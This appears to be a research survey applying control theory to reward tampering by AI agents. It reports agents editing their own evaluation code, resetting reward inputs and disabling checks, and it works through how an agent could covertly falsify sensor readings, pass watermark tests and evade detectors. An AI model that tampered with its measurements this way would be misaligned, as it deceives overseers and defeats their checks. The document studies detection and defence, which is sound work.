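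*Robust Risk-Sensitive Reinforcement Learning from Corrupted Human Feedback* (2026) counts corrupted judgements instead of corrupted states. An adversary sees each human label and may reverse it, and the learner knows the maximum number of reversals. The agent receives only one label for each run, so it can't ask for the same judgement repeatedly and take a vote.

A vote among human evaluators fails once more than half share the same bias. *Objective Decoupling in Social Reinforcement Learning* (Ghasemi and Crowley, 2026) replaces the vote with occasional trusted checks. The agent trusts an evaluator less when their scores differ from a check. In one simulation, 80% of the evaluators praised a worthless square on a grid and played down the danger of lava. Checks on the lava exposed them, and the agent learned the safe route. These checks act like reports from a safe state, but they cover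 only some of the rewards. The proof assumes that truthful evaluators match the checks better than biased ones do. Evaluators who were honest about the lava and gave false scores only for the worthless square would have passed the checks.

Honest feedback is sometimes too limited to determine what people want. *When Your AIs Deceive You* (Lang, Foote and colleagues, 2024) considers people who compare an AI assistant's runs using only its logs. Even with unlimited comparisons and a perfect model of what people infer from the logs, people with different values can make all the same comparisons. Similarly, different states of an unobservable plant can produce the same sensor readings.

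In one example, the assistant can install software with a setting that hides error messages. A successful installation leaves the same log with or without the setting, so comparisons based on the logs determine only an average of the two outcomes' values. A reward function can therefore fit all the feedback while assigning an enormous value to success with hidden errors, and an agent trained on it could learn to hide errors.

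*Robustness in the Face of Partial Identifiability in Reward Learning* (Lazzati and Metelli, 2025) proposes keeping every reward function that fits the feedback and choosing the behaviour that does best in the worst case among them. A controller that must keep the cart safe in every plausible position follows the same principle. The method protects against a wrong guess only if the true reward is among those kept, and falsified feedback could already have excluded it.

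## Which assumptions fail when the controller itself is the attacker?

The recovery theorems assume that an outsider compromises a few sensors while an honest controller runs the plant. An AI agent that receives its reward through sensors it can alter is both the controller and the attacker, so only some of the theory's assumptions still hold.

### An honest controller

Most of the theorems assume that the estimator knows the input u(t). *Quantifying Security for Networked Control Systems* also makes the common simplifying assumption that an attacker falsifies either the sensor readings or the actuator commands, but never both. An agent that runs the plant already chooses the commands, so the second assumption fails once the agent can also rewrite the readings.

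Smith (2011), in *A Decoupled Feedback Structure for Covertly Appropriating Networked Control Systems*, worked out what happens when an outside attacker controls both. In the simplest version, the controller issues u(t) and the attacker secretly adds a(t):

x(t+1) = Ax(t) + B(u(t) + a(t))

The attacker keeps a private calculation of what these additions do to the plant, starting from zero:

d(t+1) = Ad(t) + Ba(t), with d(0) = 0

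It then subtracts that effect from every reading, so the attack vector is e(t) = −Cd(t). Let h(t) = x(t) − d(t) be the state with the attacker's effect taken out. Subtracting the second equation from the first gives

h(t+1) = Ah(t) + Bu(t), with h(0) = x(0)

y(t) = Cx(t) − Cd(t) = Ch(t)

These are the equations of an untouched plant that starts in the same state. The controller receives that plant's readings and issues the commands it would have issued without the attack. The real state differs from that plant's state by d(t), which the attacker steers through a(t). Disturbances and noise don't break the equivalence, because they enter h(t) just as they would enter an untouched plant. The attacker has to know A, B and C, but not the starting state, the noise or the controller's program.

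In Smith's simulation of two irrigation canals, the attacker lowered the water in one canal by ten centimetres while that canal's reported level stayed on target. The largest sign of the attack was a three-centimetre deviation in the other canal's reported level, which lasted ten minutes. Smith judged this undetectable among noise and small disturbances.

On a nonlinear plant, the effects of u(t) and a(t) don't simply add, so subtraction fails. *Deep Learning based Covert Attack Identification for Industrial Control Systems* (2020) describes an attacker who instead simulates the plant and replaces the real readings with simulated ones. This requires a good estimate of the plant's state, which an agent that controls the plant usually has.

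### Which sensors the agent can reach

An agent that is the controller doesn't need to secretly add anything to the commands. If it also writes the command record, it can apply u(t) and report different commands v(t). Setting a(t) = u(t) − v(t) in Smith's derivation gives the readings that a plant obeying v(t) would produce.

Suppose the cart stands at 4.0 metres and the agent leaves the motor off. The agent reports that it accelerated the cart at one metre per second squared for one second, let it coast for five seconds and braked for one second. It makes the position sensors report 4.0, 4.5, 5.5, 6.5, 7.5, 8.5, 9.5 and 10.0 metres, and the speedometers report 0 metres per second in the first and last readings and 1 in the others. The record then shows a perfect run, although the cart never moved.

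Whether the agent can do this undetected depends on what it can't alter. The table shows when an agent can make a cart at 4.0 metres appear to have reached 10.0. The table assumes exact sensors, an accurate model and an evaluator who knows which record the agent hasn't altered.

| Only honest record | Starting state known | Starting state unknown |
|---|---|---|
| None | Yes | Yes |
| Command log | No | Yes |
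| One speedometer | No | Yes |
| One position sensor | No | No |

If the evaluator knows where the cart started and has an accurate command log, it can calculate the whole trip without any sensors, although on a real track small disturbances would make the calculation drift. If the start is unknown, the agent can shift every position reading by six metres to make it look as if the cart was at the mark all along. The log and the speedometer readings are as consistent with these false positions as with the true ones.

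The results on actuator attacks imply that, in general, the evaluator should discard every sensor the agent can reach. If the remaining sensors determine the state even when the inputs are unknown, the agent can't hide the plant's state. The evaluator knows which sensors could be false, so it only needs to be able to recover the state without those sensors. If it didn't know, the state would have to be recoverable after removing any set of sensors twice that size. Guarantees that rely on knowing the input u(t) fail unless someone other than the agent records the commands.

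### Secrets

A watermark tests whether the readings respond to a secret signal in the command. Smith's attacker passes the test without knowing the secret, because the watermark is part of u(t) and h(t) responds to it exactly as the untouched plant would. Pasqualetti and colleagues also concluded that, against any attacker who knows the plant model and its full state, a monitor that injects test signals can detect no more attacks than one that only observes. So even if someone else generated the watermark and kept it from the agent, the agent could pass the test by falsifying every sensor that responds to its hidden commands.

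Coding the readings secretly works better. *Quantifying Security for Networked Control Systems* describes a version in which one filter scrambles the readings and a matching filter at the receiver restores them, so an attacker who subtracts Cd(t) from a scrambled reading leaves a trace. But an agent that uses the restored readings for control may have the receiver's filter, and can then work out the one that scrambles them. The code protects an evaluator only if the evaluator has a separate copy of the readings, scrambled with a filter that the agent doesn't have.

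### How many sensors, and for how long

Control engineers justify the bound s by the attacker's limited resources and the distance between sensors. But an agent's reach depends on its permissions, on passwords shared between machines, and on its own skill, which training improves. *The Hammer and the Nuke*, an essay on AI robustness, formalizes this difference. In a standard robust decision problem, the designer fixes in advance what the adversary can do. When an agent tampers with its own reward, the possible falsifications depend on its policy, the rule by which it chooses actions. This makes s a result of the agent's behaviour, which a wiring diagram doesn't show. The theorem still holds for each value of s, but the designer no longer knows which value applies.

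The assumption that sensors fail independently is even less accurate. In the spoofing incidents described earlier, one transmitter or one infected controller falsified several readings. An agent can likewise falsify every sensor it can reach, so all those sensors belong in a single group. For example, five test files in a folder that the agent can edit count as one sensor.

The assumption that the set of attacked sensors stays fixed is easier to rescue. Fawzi and colleagues defended it by arguing that capturing a sensor takes time and no attacker would give one up. But an agent with access to ten log files can easily edit a different one every second. The recovery theorem allows an attacked sensor to give correct readings some of the time, so it still holds if the agent falsifies no more than s different sensors during the stretch of readings that the estimator uses. Shortening that stretch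 helps, but the cart's estimator needs two readings per sensor. An agent that falsifies one sensor at a time could falsify two in that stretch, and the five-sensor cart is only guaranteed to tolerate one.

### An accurate plant model

Engineers can measure the matrices A and C for a tank of water, but nobody has equivalent equations for an agent that writes software or runs a business. Without them, an evaluator can't check one quantity against another, as the cart's estimator checks speed against position. Comparing several readings of the same quantity still works if the agent can tamper with fewer than half of them.

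C also defines what counts as a false reading. *Reward Tampering Problems and Solutions in Reinforcement Learning* (Everitt, Hutter and colleagues, 2019) gives the example of an agent that puts a picture in front of its camera. The camera still shows whatever is in front of it, so the reading is false only relative to what the designer meant it to show. What the reading should show is obvious for a level gauge, but for a task such as "be helpful", someone has to spell it out first.

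The covert attack also needs an accurate model, but not a perfect one. The heated tank from earlier keeps 0.8 of its excess temperature at each step and has random disturbances with a standard deviation of 1 degree. Suppose the attacker's model uses 0.79 instead of 0.8, and the attacker adds a constant hidden command of 1. The tank warms by 5 degrees, but the attacker subtracts only 4.76 from the sensor readings. The monitor's predictions are wrong by about 0.05 degrees on average, and it would need about 4,000 readings to distinguish an error that small clearly from the disturbances.

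Smith adds that the attacker's model only has to be accurate to within the modelling error that the controller tolerates. Engineers build in that tolerance because real plants vary, and the more they build in, the less accurate a covert attacker's model has to be.

### Why an agent would tamper

An outside attacker wants to harm the plant and falsifies readings to hide the harm, but an agent rewarded through its readings gains from the false reading itself. Harm to the plant is a side effect, and the agent has reason to avoid an alarm only if the alarm would reduce its reward.

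Worst-case bounds on the error an undetected attack can cause still hold, because they don't depend on what the attacker wants. But an operator can no longer assume that attacks are rare, since the same training that teaches the agent its job also rewards it for tampering.

Everitt and colleagues analyse such motives with causal influence diagrams. A square stands for a decision by the agent, a diamond for the reward it maximises, and a circle for anything else that can vary. An arrow means that one thing can affect another. The agent can have an incentive to change something in order to raise its reward only if a chain of arrows runs from one of its decisions, through that thing, to the reward. The cart has two such chains:

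u(0) → x(1) → y(1) → reward

u(0) → e(1) → y(1) → reward

The designer wants the agent to earn its reward by changing the state x(1), but the agent can also earn it by changing the false amount e(1). Standard secure state estimation has no arrow from u(0) to e(1), because in that setting the false amounts come from an attacker other than the controller.

In one example, a self-driving car finds a bug in its satellite receiver that makes the car appear to have arrived, and it stops driving. In another, an agent in a small grid world earns reward for each diamond it sees in a goal area. It sees only four squares at a time, and visiting a certain square adds a fake diamond to its view, like a small picture taped to the lens. The agent earns the most reward by filling its view with fakes and then walking to the goal area.

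A chain of arrows in the diagram shows only that an incentive is possible. The agent may have no way to alter the sensor, or may get more reward from honest work. The absence of a chain rules the incentive out, provided the diagram includes every real influence.

Everitt and colleagues also identify a natural deterrent to tampering. If the agent chooses its actions using the same readings that determine its reward, falsifying them deprives it of some of the information it needs to act. Giving the reward its own sensors removes this deterrent, so separate sensors can make tampering more likely if the agent can reach them.

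### Does an advanced agent want the reward itself?

Cohen, Hutter and Osborne (2022) argue in *Advanced Artificial Agents Intervene in the Provision of Reward* that observation alone can never teach an agent to ignore the reward channel. A reward signals that something about the world is satisfactory. An agent that has to learn what that something is can hypothesize either that the reward depends on the state of the world or that it depends on whatever number arrives through the channel.

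While the reward channel is accurate, the hypothesis that reward depends on the state of the world and the hypothesis that only the number counts predict the same rewards, much as two different states can produce the same sensor readings. Their predictions differ only when something falsifies the channel. An agent that falsifies it sees its reward rise although the world has not improved, which supports the hypothesis that only the number counts. The experiment therefore cannot support the first hypothesis, which is the one the designer prefers.

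Cohen sets out the argument's six assumptions in a follow-up essay, *AI X-risk >35% mostly based on a recent peer-reviewed argument*, and considers where each might fail.

| Assumption | Where it might fail |
|---|---|
| The agent forms hypotheses about its surroundings at least as well as a person | An agent that never asks where its reward comes from |
| It weighs the costs and benefits of learning sensibly | Very pessimistic agents, or agents that stay close to imitating people |
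| It has no strong initial bias against the "only the number counts" hypothesis | An agent that has only ever seen chessboards |
| Testing the two hypotheses is cheap | An agent that cares only about the near future |
| With enough possible actions, it can probably achieve whatever theory doesn't rule out | An agent sealed in with its human operator during each task |
| It can beat a weaker opponent in any contest that it is possible to win | Few cases, in Cohen's view |

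Critics object mainly to the idea that trained agents pursue reward. They argue that reward strengthens whatever computation came before it. A program trained to win at chess may end up with the goal of winning at chess rather than increasing the number that recorded its wins. They point out that people, whose brains also learn from reward, mostly don't try to maximise the brain's reward signal.

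Cohen replies that an agent can't do some tasks well without deliberately seeking reward. For example, an agent that gets fifty tries at each of a series of unfamiliar video games has to find out what produces reward and then do it. Cohen also rejects the comparison with people, because many human desires are innate rather than learned from reward. The critics answer that an agent can pursue a high score for some other reason, just as a person might because they enjoy games.

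The dispute matters less for agents that tamper during training. If a false reading earns reward, training strengthens the behaviour that produced it, whatever the agent's goals. Cohen's argument is needed to explain why an agent that behaved honestly throughout training might tamper later, once it infers that controlling the channel would increase its reward.

### How much of control theory carries over

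Perrier (2025) argues in *Out of Control* that formal control theory should be central to AI alignment. Much alignment research reports how particular models behaved in particular tests, and Perrier objects that such results are hard to generalise or compare. Perrier divides an AI system into ten layers, from hardware to social institutions, and examines what developers can measure and control at each.

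Its worked example treats the AI model as the plant and the developer as the controller. Training adjusts the model's weights w(t), the numbers that determine its behaviour, and the developer sees a single safety score:

w(t+1) = w(t) − u(t) + noise

y(t) = cᵀw(t) + noise

Standard methods can then hold the score near a target. Perrier acknowledges the main objection, that such methods are infeasible for systems this complicated, but answers that stochastic control can still give probabilities where certainty isn't possible.

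The example has random noise but no attacker. With one score, p is 1, so a developer could not correct any falsification by a model that influences its own evaluation. Repeating the test wouldn't help, because A is the identity matrix here, so every score measures the same combination of weights, cᵀw, and gives no information about other combinations. Perrier's approach would need several scores, with enough of them beyond the model's influence, to cover a model that games its tests.

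*The Hammer and the Nuke* connects tampering to robust decision problems instead. Let R be the true reward and ν the false amount added to it. Leaving aside any discount on later rewards, a designer who fears an outside adversary looks for the policy π that solves

max over π, min over ν, of the expected total of R + ν

A tampering agent solves

max over π, max over ν, of the expected total of R + ν

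where ν can be any falsification that π is able to bring about. The essay draws a useful conclusion from the change of sign. Training an agent to do well under the worst false rewards doesn't teach it to refuse favourable ones.

The essay also claims that an agent has no reason to tamper if its actions don't depend on the state of the reward channel. This doesn't follow, because an agent that always begins by setting its reward to the maximum, whatever the channel held before, meets the condition and still tampers. The condition restricts how the agent responds to the channel but doesn't stop the agent from changing it. The essay concedes that nobody knows how to specify which parts of the physical world make up the channel, and that its model doesn't cover an agent that rewrites its own program or builds a successor.

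Other researchers' arguments cast doubt on whether a linear plant with an attacker limited to s sensors can describe open-ended tasks. Cohen holds that anyone who says an advanced agent has no easy way to interfere with its reward must prove it, since the claim covers a vast range of possible plans. Without such a proof, the bound s is in question. Cohen also thinks designers can't write an accurate model of the world by hand, so the matrices A and C would be unavailable. For that reason, Cohen rejects the belief-based rewards that Everitt and colleagues propose as a remedy. Everitt and colleagues don't expect isolation or encryption to protect the reward process indefinitely as agents become more capable, so a sensor that is secure now may later become vulnerable.

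These doubts weaken the theory's guarantees far more than its impossibility results. The proof that identical readings must receive identical scores doesn't assume a linear plant or a count of sensors, so it applies to a software agent as fully as to a cart. A guarantee, however, requires someone to name readings that the agent can't alter and to state how they depend on the outcome. An engineer can do both for the water level in a tank with a sealed gauge. When the task is to write useful software, a developer can seal the tests but can only guess how passing them relates to usefulness.

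## Do trained AI systems tamper with their measurements, and can it be detected?

Researchers have found AI agents changing their own evaluation code in ways that can produce false scores, and the best detectors catch most such changes in tests. Almost all the evidence comes from small simulated worlds and from agents that write software.

### Three ways to earn a false reward

Suppose a cart earns a point whenever its position sensor reads ten metres, because its designer wants it to stop there. An agent could collect unearned points in three ways:

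- **Exploiting a flawed measure.** The agent rolls the cart back and forth across the mark and never stops. The readings are correct, but the rule pays for the wrong thing.
- **Altering the measurement.** The agent leaves the cart at four metres and adds six to each reading.
- **Altering the reward code.** The agent rewrites the program so that every reading earns a point.

The theory of attacked sensors represents an altered measurement as a nonzero attack vector e(t). When an agent exploits a flawed reward rule, e(t) is zero and the estimator recovers the true state, so the designer needs a better rule rather than a better estimator. Altering the reward code also leaves e(t) at zero. In that case, recovering the state helps only if someone recomputes the score with a copy of the code that the agent can't reach.

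A reading can be false even when no agent has tampered with it. *The Fly That Stopped* (Moutesidis, 2026) describes a program that tests websites for security holes and was rewarded for trying new things. Some of its tools left the web address blank in the log, so the check for repeats failed and the program earned the novelty reward every time it ran them. Two versions of the program each kept rerunning a tool that always failed, but the version whose tool left the address blank scored +44.4, while the one whose tool recorded it scored −8.1. In control terms, this was a fault rather than an attack, but versions that learned from reward had already trained on the false scores, and Moutesidis had to rerun the whole comparison.

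### Agents that could reset their own reward signal

*Found by Search, Broken by a Shortcut* (Metoyer, November 2026) tested what happens when an agent can directly change a quantity that its reward depends on. The agents learned DoorKey, a small grid world in which they must pick up a key, unlock a door and reach a goal. Besides the reward for reaching the goal, they had four artificial needs: to see new views, pick things up, put them down, and open or close doors and boxes. Each need was a number that fell when the agent did the matching action. The agent's "drive" was the weighted sum of the squares of these numbers, and the agent earned reward whenever its drive fell.

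Metoyer trained agents on 240 candidate versions of this reward, selected one that helped them learn, and then retrained agents on it with and without a free action that set every need to zero. Agents learned to solve the task in all 20 training runs without this action, but in only four of 20 with it. Their average success rate over the whole of training was 83% without the action and 14% with it. Agents that received only the task reward averaged 29%, although those runs used different random seeds.

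The reset action didn't exist during the search, so the search couldn't select for rewards that resisted it. Metoyer concludes that designers should include the exploits they can foresee when they select a reward.

It would be natural to assume that these agents gave up the task because pressing the reset paid better. A companion study, Metoyer (2026), in *Satisfied, Not Solving*, found otherwise in a similar set-up with a hand-designed reward. There the agents had three needs, each starting at 0.5, so the drive started at 3 × 0.5² = 0.75. Each step pays the drive before the step minus the drive after it. Over an episode the intermediate values cancel:

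total reward from needs = starting drive − final drive ≤ 0.75

An agent that never reaches the goal can therefore earn at most 0.75, however often it presses the reset. Metoyer checked 200 layouts of the grid and found that on every one an agent could earn at least 1.46 by pressing the reset once or twice and then solving the task. The behaviour that earns the most reward includes a little tampering but still solves the task.

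The trained agents didn't find that behaviour. With the reset available, two of 80 runs solved DoorKey, compared with 71 of 80 without it. On a second task, none of the 20 runs succeeded with the reset, compared with all 20 without it. The DoorKey agents' choices stayed close to random. They pressed the reset on 6% to 27% of steps, depending on the settings, while an agent choosing at random among the seven actions would press it on 14%. Metoyer therefore describes the result as a failure to learn the task, not as learning to tamper.

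One likely reason is that the reset removes the guidance the needs were meant to give. At the start of an episode, picking up the key lowers one need from 0.5 to zero and gives a reward of about 0.25. Sixteen steps after a reset, the same need has grown back only to 0.1 in the slower setting, so picking up the key gives a reward of about 0.01. But this can't be the whole explanation, because agents with no needs solved DoorKey in 11 of 20 runs, while agents with needs they could reset solved it in one of 20 on the same seeds.

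The incentive analysis in the previous section covers what an agent could gain by tampering. Here, access to the reset did great harm even though the agent gained nothing by using it heavily, so a designer who checks only what the best possible agent would do could miss the problem.

Agents solved the task again when the penalty for each press was large enough. With a penalty of 0.01 per press, three of 20 runs solved it. With a penalty of 0.1, all 20 did, although they learned more slowly than agents without the reset. Such a penalty requires someone to detect every act of tampering, which is easy when tampering is a single labelled action.

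Agents in the same grid world could also exploit a flawed measure. Picking up the key relieves a need, so an agent can earn reward by dropping the key and picking it up again. None of the 20 agents did this persistently when the needs grew slowly, but 18 of 20 did when the needs grew about five times as fast. This didn't benefit the agents either, because their other two needs kept rising.

Metoyer classifies the reset as tampering with the reward function's input, because it changes the needs but not the formula that converts them into reward. In terms of sensor attacks, the agent controls every reading that determines that part of its reward, so no estimator could recover what the needs would have been without the reset.

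### Coding agents that edit their own evaluation

A language model that works as an agent runs inside a harness, the program that calls the model, gives it tools and stores its results. Some systems try to improve themselves by repeatedly editing their harness, testing each new version and keeping those that score best. If the harness also contains the scoring program, an edit can raise the score without improving the agent. *Auditing Harness Tampering in Self-Improving Agents* (Wang, Zhang and Shao, 2026) illustrates this with a two-line edit that replaces the measured accuracy with 1.0 just before the program saves it.

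An audit published in September 2026 covered the public records of five systems. Four of them edit their own harness or workflow. The fifth, ScientistOne, is an automated research system whose agents edit the workspaces they work in. A language model, GPT 5.6 Luna, read the changes made in each iteration and reported any that broke a rule of honest evaluation.

| System | Iterations with at least one finding | Average findings still present in the final best agent |
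|---|---|---|
| ADAS | 84.6% | Not traceable |
| HyperAgents | 73.6% | 5.2 |
| DGM | 63.1% | 3.5 |
| ScientistOne | 29.6% | 1.0 |
| AFlow | 18.3% | 0.3 |

In HyperAgents and DGM, which ran for 80 to 100 iterations, some changes from the first ten iterations were still active in the final agent. Each new version inherits its parent's code, so a false score can help a version survive and pass on the edit that produced the score.

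Wang and colleagues label a change by what it does to the code, regardless of what the model intended or whether the score rose, so these percentages are not rates of deliberate cheating. Their categories also include using data without permission and losing track of which version produced a result. Problems of the last type made up 48% of the findings for AFlow, while 59% of the findings for HyperAgents were in the code that evaluates the agent.

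The auditor also makes mistakes. In a test with planted edits, it found 74.9% of the tampered ones and wrongly flagged 6.3% of the harmless ones. One iteration can contain many edits, and if each harmless edit had an independent 6.3% chance of being flagged, an iteration with ten harmless edits would have a 48% chance of at least one false alarm. The planted harmless edits closely resembled the tampered ones, so ordinary edits may cause fewer false alarms. Wang and colleagues checked a sample of the auditor's reports by hand, but the exact percentages depend heavily on one model's judgement.

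Models can also tamper within a single task. Wang and colleagues cite earlier work in which agents disabled checks in the code, obtained the correct answers in advance or falsified intermediate results. According to Metoyer's summary, a 2024 study by Denison and colleagues found that language models trained in environments they could game can go on to tamper with their own reward.

To limit cheating by AI agents, the US standards agency NIST (2025) advises evaluators to review records of the agent's work with the help of AI tools, close loopholes in the tasks, and state the rules clearly in the prompt. Closing loopholes addresses flawed measures, but an agent that can edit the tests may still falsify a well-designed measure, so evaluators also need to check the records.

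### Telling real success from falsified success

An auditor who reads code changes needs to know what honest evaluation code looks like. For many tasks, nobody can say in advance what tampering would look like, so researchers have tried to train detectors without labelled examples of it. *Benchmarks for Detecting Measurement Tampering* (Roger, Greenblatt and colleagues, 2023) introduced the first datasets for this purpose.

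Each case in the datasets has a text describing what happened, several yes-or-no measurements of whether the desired outcome occurred, and a true answer hidden from the detector during training. In the trusted set, the cases are simple and the measurements always match the truth. In the untrusted set, the cases are harder and the measurements are sometimes all positive even though the outcome didn't occur. The detector has to distinguish these fake positives from real ones.

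| Dataset | The text | The measurements | The question |
|---|---|---|---|
| Diamond in a vault | A short program in which a "protector" and a "robber" act on a vault | The vault's greatest shine, its greatest hardness and its printed description | Is the diamond still there? |
| Generated stories | A story about an AI with a profit target | The bank's website, a call to the bank and a review of transactions | Does the account really hold the money? |
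| Text properties | A passage and a list of rules for rewriting it | Whether the rewritten passage has positive emotions, predictions and a film reference | Did the original passage meet the last rule's condition? |
| Function correctness | A function, its description and five to ten tests | The result of each test | Is the function correct? |

In one diamond case, the robber takes the diamond but leaves a rock that is just as hard. The protector has replaced the parts of the program that report the vault's shine and description. The hardness, shine and description measurements are all positive, although the diamond is gone.

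The function dataset tests for flawed measures rather than altered ones. In one example, a function that should add two numbers instead doubles the first. The tests and their results are unaltered, but the function passes because both tests, 1 + 1 and 2 + 2, add a number to itself.

### How the first detectors worked

Roger and colleagues trained a language model on each dataset to predict the measurements from the text. They then tried several ways to turn this predictor into a detector. Most use a probe, a small classifier that takes the model's internal activations as input.

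- **Probing for evidence of tampering.** When some measurements are positive and others negative, something has probably interfered with them. The probe learns to separate these cases from trusted ones, in the hope that it will also recognise cases where the interference succeeded completely.
- **Dirtiness probing.** The probe learns to separate trusted positives from untrusted positives. Both real and fake positives in the untrusted set are unfamiliar, but the fake ones may look stranger.
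- **Probing after concept erasure.** The researchers remove from the activations the direction that shows whether all the measurements are positive. They then train a probe on the trusted set, so that it has to rely on something else, ideally the true outcome.
- **Exclusion fine-tuning.** The model learns to predict whether all the measurements are positive, but without the untrusted cases in which some are negative. This is meant to stop it from basing that prediction on signs of tampering.

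They scored each detector by how often it rated a randomly chosen real positive above a randomly chosen fake one. A score of 0.5 is no better than guessing, and 1 is perfect. They compared the detectors with simple baselines and with a detector trained on the true answers, which served as a ceiling.

On the diamond dataset, four methods beat the baselines. Roger and colleagues describe these methods as close to the ceiling in one place but well short of it in another. On the stories, probing for evidence of tampering did best but was still far from the ceiling. One baseline scored well below 0.5, so it tended to rate fake successes above real ones. On text properties, probing for evidence of tampering and dirtiness probing both beat the baselines, but neither came close to the ceiling. On function correctness, no method beat the simple baselines.

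The predictor's accuracy may explain some of these differences. On the same scale from 0.5 to 1, it scored 0.97 at predicting individual measurements in the diamond dataset and 0.92 in the stories, but only 0.84 for text properties and 0.77 for functions. The last two datasets also lack cases in which a failed attempt at tampering leaves strong evidence, which the evidence probe is designed to find.

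### What takes the place of the plant model

A residual test compares sensor readings with a plant model's predictions. In Roger and colleagues' benchmarks, a language model makes the predictions, but its training data includes falsified measurements. When the diamond program replaces the code that reports shine, a model that predicts well will predict the false value. A residual test would miss the tampering because the prediction matches the reading. The detectors therefore use the model's activations instead of the gap between prediction and reading.

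In a fake positive, all the measurements are false, so they can't reveal the truth by themselves. The same is true when an attacker controls every sensor on a plant. Detection is possible only because the text is a separate record that the attacker hasn't falsified. In the diamond dataset, the text is like an accurate command log for a plant whose starting state is known. The diamond starts in the vault, and anyone who followed the program line by line could work out whether it is still there at the end.

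It is hard to train the detector to report what the text implies because, in the trusted set, "the diamond is there" and "all the measurements are positive" are always true or false together. A detector could learn either rule and make no mistakes on that set, so we can't tell from the trusted labels which one it has learned. The rules disagree only on fake positives, which the trusted set doesn't contain.

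Control engineers can calculate a false-alarm rate for a residual test, but no one can use the trusted set to calculate one for hard cases. An honest but unfamiliar case might look as strange as a falsified one. Roger and colleagues avoid choosing an alarm threshold by scoring only how well a detector ranks the cases, but anyone who used such a detector would have to choose one.

### Newer detectors

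Daniels, Armstrong and colleagues (2025), in *ACE and Diverse Generalization via Selective Disagreement*, approach the problem by learning both rules at once. Their method, ACE, works as follows:

1. Train two classifiers to give the correct answers on the trusted cases.
2. Run both on new, unlabelled cases and find those where they are most likely to disagree.
3. Train each classifier to give its own answer more confidently on those cases, then repeat.

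If this works on the diamond dataset, one classifier learns whether the diamond is there and the other learns whether the measurements are positive. Someone can then choose between them by checking the true answer in a few hard cases. Daniels and colleagues report that ACE is competitive with earlier methods on Roger and colleagues' benchmark, even though it doesn't use the untrusted measurements.

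ACE needs an assumption about how often the two rules disagree. In tests on six other image and language datasets, a version that assumed at least 10% disagreement did best when the actual rate was 10%. A version that assumed at least 50% did best when the actual rate was 50% or more, but performed poorly when it was lower. Secure state estimation assumes an upper limit on how many sensors an attacker controls, whereas ACE assumes a lower limit on how often the rules disagree. ACE would therefore have little to learn from if tampering were very rare.

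Another assumption is that every case in the trusted set is honest, though nobody can be certain of this. *Mechanistic Anomaly Detection via Functional Attribution* (2026) tests a method on trusted sets in which up to 5% of cases contain the same trigger as the anomalies, and detection worsened only gradually. Because the method takes a lot of compute, the paper suggests running it only on cases that a faster monitor has flagged as suspicious.

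Current language models can check a record of code changes for tampering. Wang and colleagues compared several models on edits they had planted. When told which lines to judge, Claude Opus 5 was right 90.4% of the time. Finding the tampered lines within a large change was harder, and the results show the same trade-off between missed tampering and false alarms that comes with setting an alarm threshold.

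| Auditor | Tampered edits found | Harmless edits wrongly flagged |
|---|---|---|
| GPT 5.6 Sol | 86.7% | 9.3% |
| Claude Opus 5 | 84.2% | 9.4% |
| GPT 5.6 Luna | 74.9% | 6.3% |
| Gemini 3.7 Flash | 24.8% | 0.2% |
| Qwen 3.5 9B, trained for the task | 83.4% | 81.2% |

The small Qwen model finds almost as much tampering as the best auditors, but only because it flags nearly everything. Luna's audit cost about 3% as much as Sol's, so an operator could afford to run it on every change and send the changes it flags to a stronger model.

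These scores aren't directly comparable with those on the 2023 benchmark. A code auditor receives the original files as well as the changes and can draw on general knowledge of how evaluation programs should work. That knowledge serves the same purpose as a plant model, but nobody can write it as equations or prove what the auditor will miss.

A high score on fixed examples is also weak evidence that a detector will work against an agent that adapts. Roger and colleagues did not optimize their falsified cases to evade detection, and they suggest testing detectors against agents trained to avoid being flagged. An agent that loses reward whenever a detector flags it could learn to tamper in ways the detector misses, like a stealthy attacker on a physical plant.

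### From grid worlds and code to physical sensors

In a grid world, the experimenter makes tampering a single action that always works. The experimenter can then count every use of that action and compare otherwise identical agents, as Metoyer did, and can find failures that an analysis of incentives would miss. But this doesn't measure how likely a robot is to discover that holding a magnet near a wheel sensor changes its reading. The robot would have to find a sequence of physical actions, many of which would bring no reward until the last one worked.

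Coding agents find ways to change their evaluations even when they aren't given an explicit means of doing so. But their measurements, records and scoring programs are all files, so a single edit can falsify all of them. A program can save an accuracy of 1.0 without making any other number agree with it, while false readings from several physical sensors have to agree with one another over time. In this respect, a well-instrumented machine is probably harder for an agent to deceive than the evidence from code suggests.

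It may also overstate how easy the agent would be to catch. Every edit to a file can leave a record of the old and new text, and Wang and colleagues' auditors read those records. A magnet beside a wheel sensor or a heater beside a thermometer changes no file, so a code auditor would find nothing. Detecting that kind of tampering requires other sensors and a model of the plant.

The evidence from code applies most directly when physical readings pass through software that the agent can edit. Stuxnet falsified readings in a plant's control software. An agent with permission to edit such software could do the same with skills that coding agents already use.

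## How can a reward channel be made harder to corrupt?

Designers can make measurements harder to falsify, or change the training so that falsifying them no longer benefits the agent. They can also limit how hard an agent optimizes for a high score, examine why a result looks good, or check some results in a way the agent can't influence. Each method depends on assumptions about what the agent can reach and what information it has.

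### Sensors that are harder to falsify than the task

An agent rewarded for a full tank has little reason to falsify the gauge if filling the tank is easier. The Alignment Research Center (ARC), which looks for alignment methods that work even in the worst case, has considered relying on this. In ARC's *Can we efficiently distinguish different mechanisms?*, Paul Christiano imagines engineers installing many redundant sensors, studying how someone could compromise them, and paying people to try.

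Christiano gives several reasons for hope. It is hard to imagine a human rebellion today succeeding without leaving a trace. Defenders can use AI systems to design sensors and find their weak points. A judge only has to decide whether a record could be the result of tampering, not prove that it was, and can reject anything odd that an honest agent could have avoided. In control theory this is detection, which needs less redundancy than recovery. Under this standard, the judge will sometimes reject honest work.

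Christiano has two worries about hardening sensors. First, if a "sensor reading" is whatever number ends up in a data centre, an agent can change that number without touching the cameras. An AI system that took over the data centre could also erase all the evidence. Second, hardened sensors don't change what the agent is trying to do. The most capable AI systems might all tamper if they could, with only the balance of physical power preventing them, and a single mistaken assumption could upset that balance. Christiano allows that careful study of the actual risks might ease this second worry. Hardening sensors a little at a time is also risky because the system may work well for years before an agent finds a falsification that nobody can detect.

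A less demanding version hardens the sensors only enough that an agent can't falsify them by accident. An agent that does falsify them must then be doing so deliberately, and an overseer might be able to tell plans that aim at tampering from plans that don't. Christiano considers that last step unproved, since an agent might produce successful plans without distinguishing between the two kinds.

Cryptography could make some measurements very hard to fake. Suppose a camera guards a diamond, and the diamond contains a tiny tag with a secret key. A laser keeps sending the tag new challenges, and the camera records the tag's replies, which only something with the key could compute. Old footage would contain the wrong replies. To fake the video, a thief would have to use the gap between two frames to either extract the key or redirect the signals between the tag and the camera.

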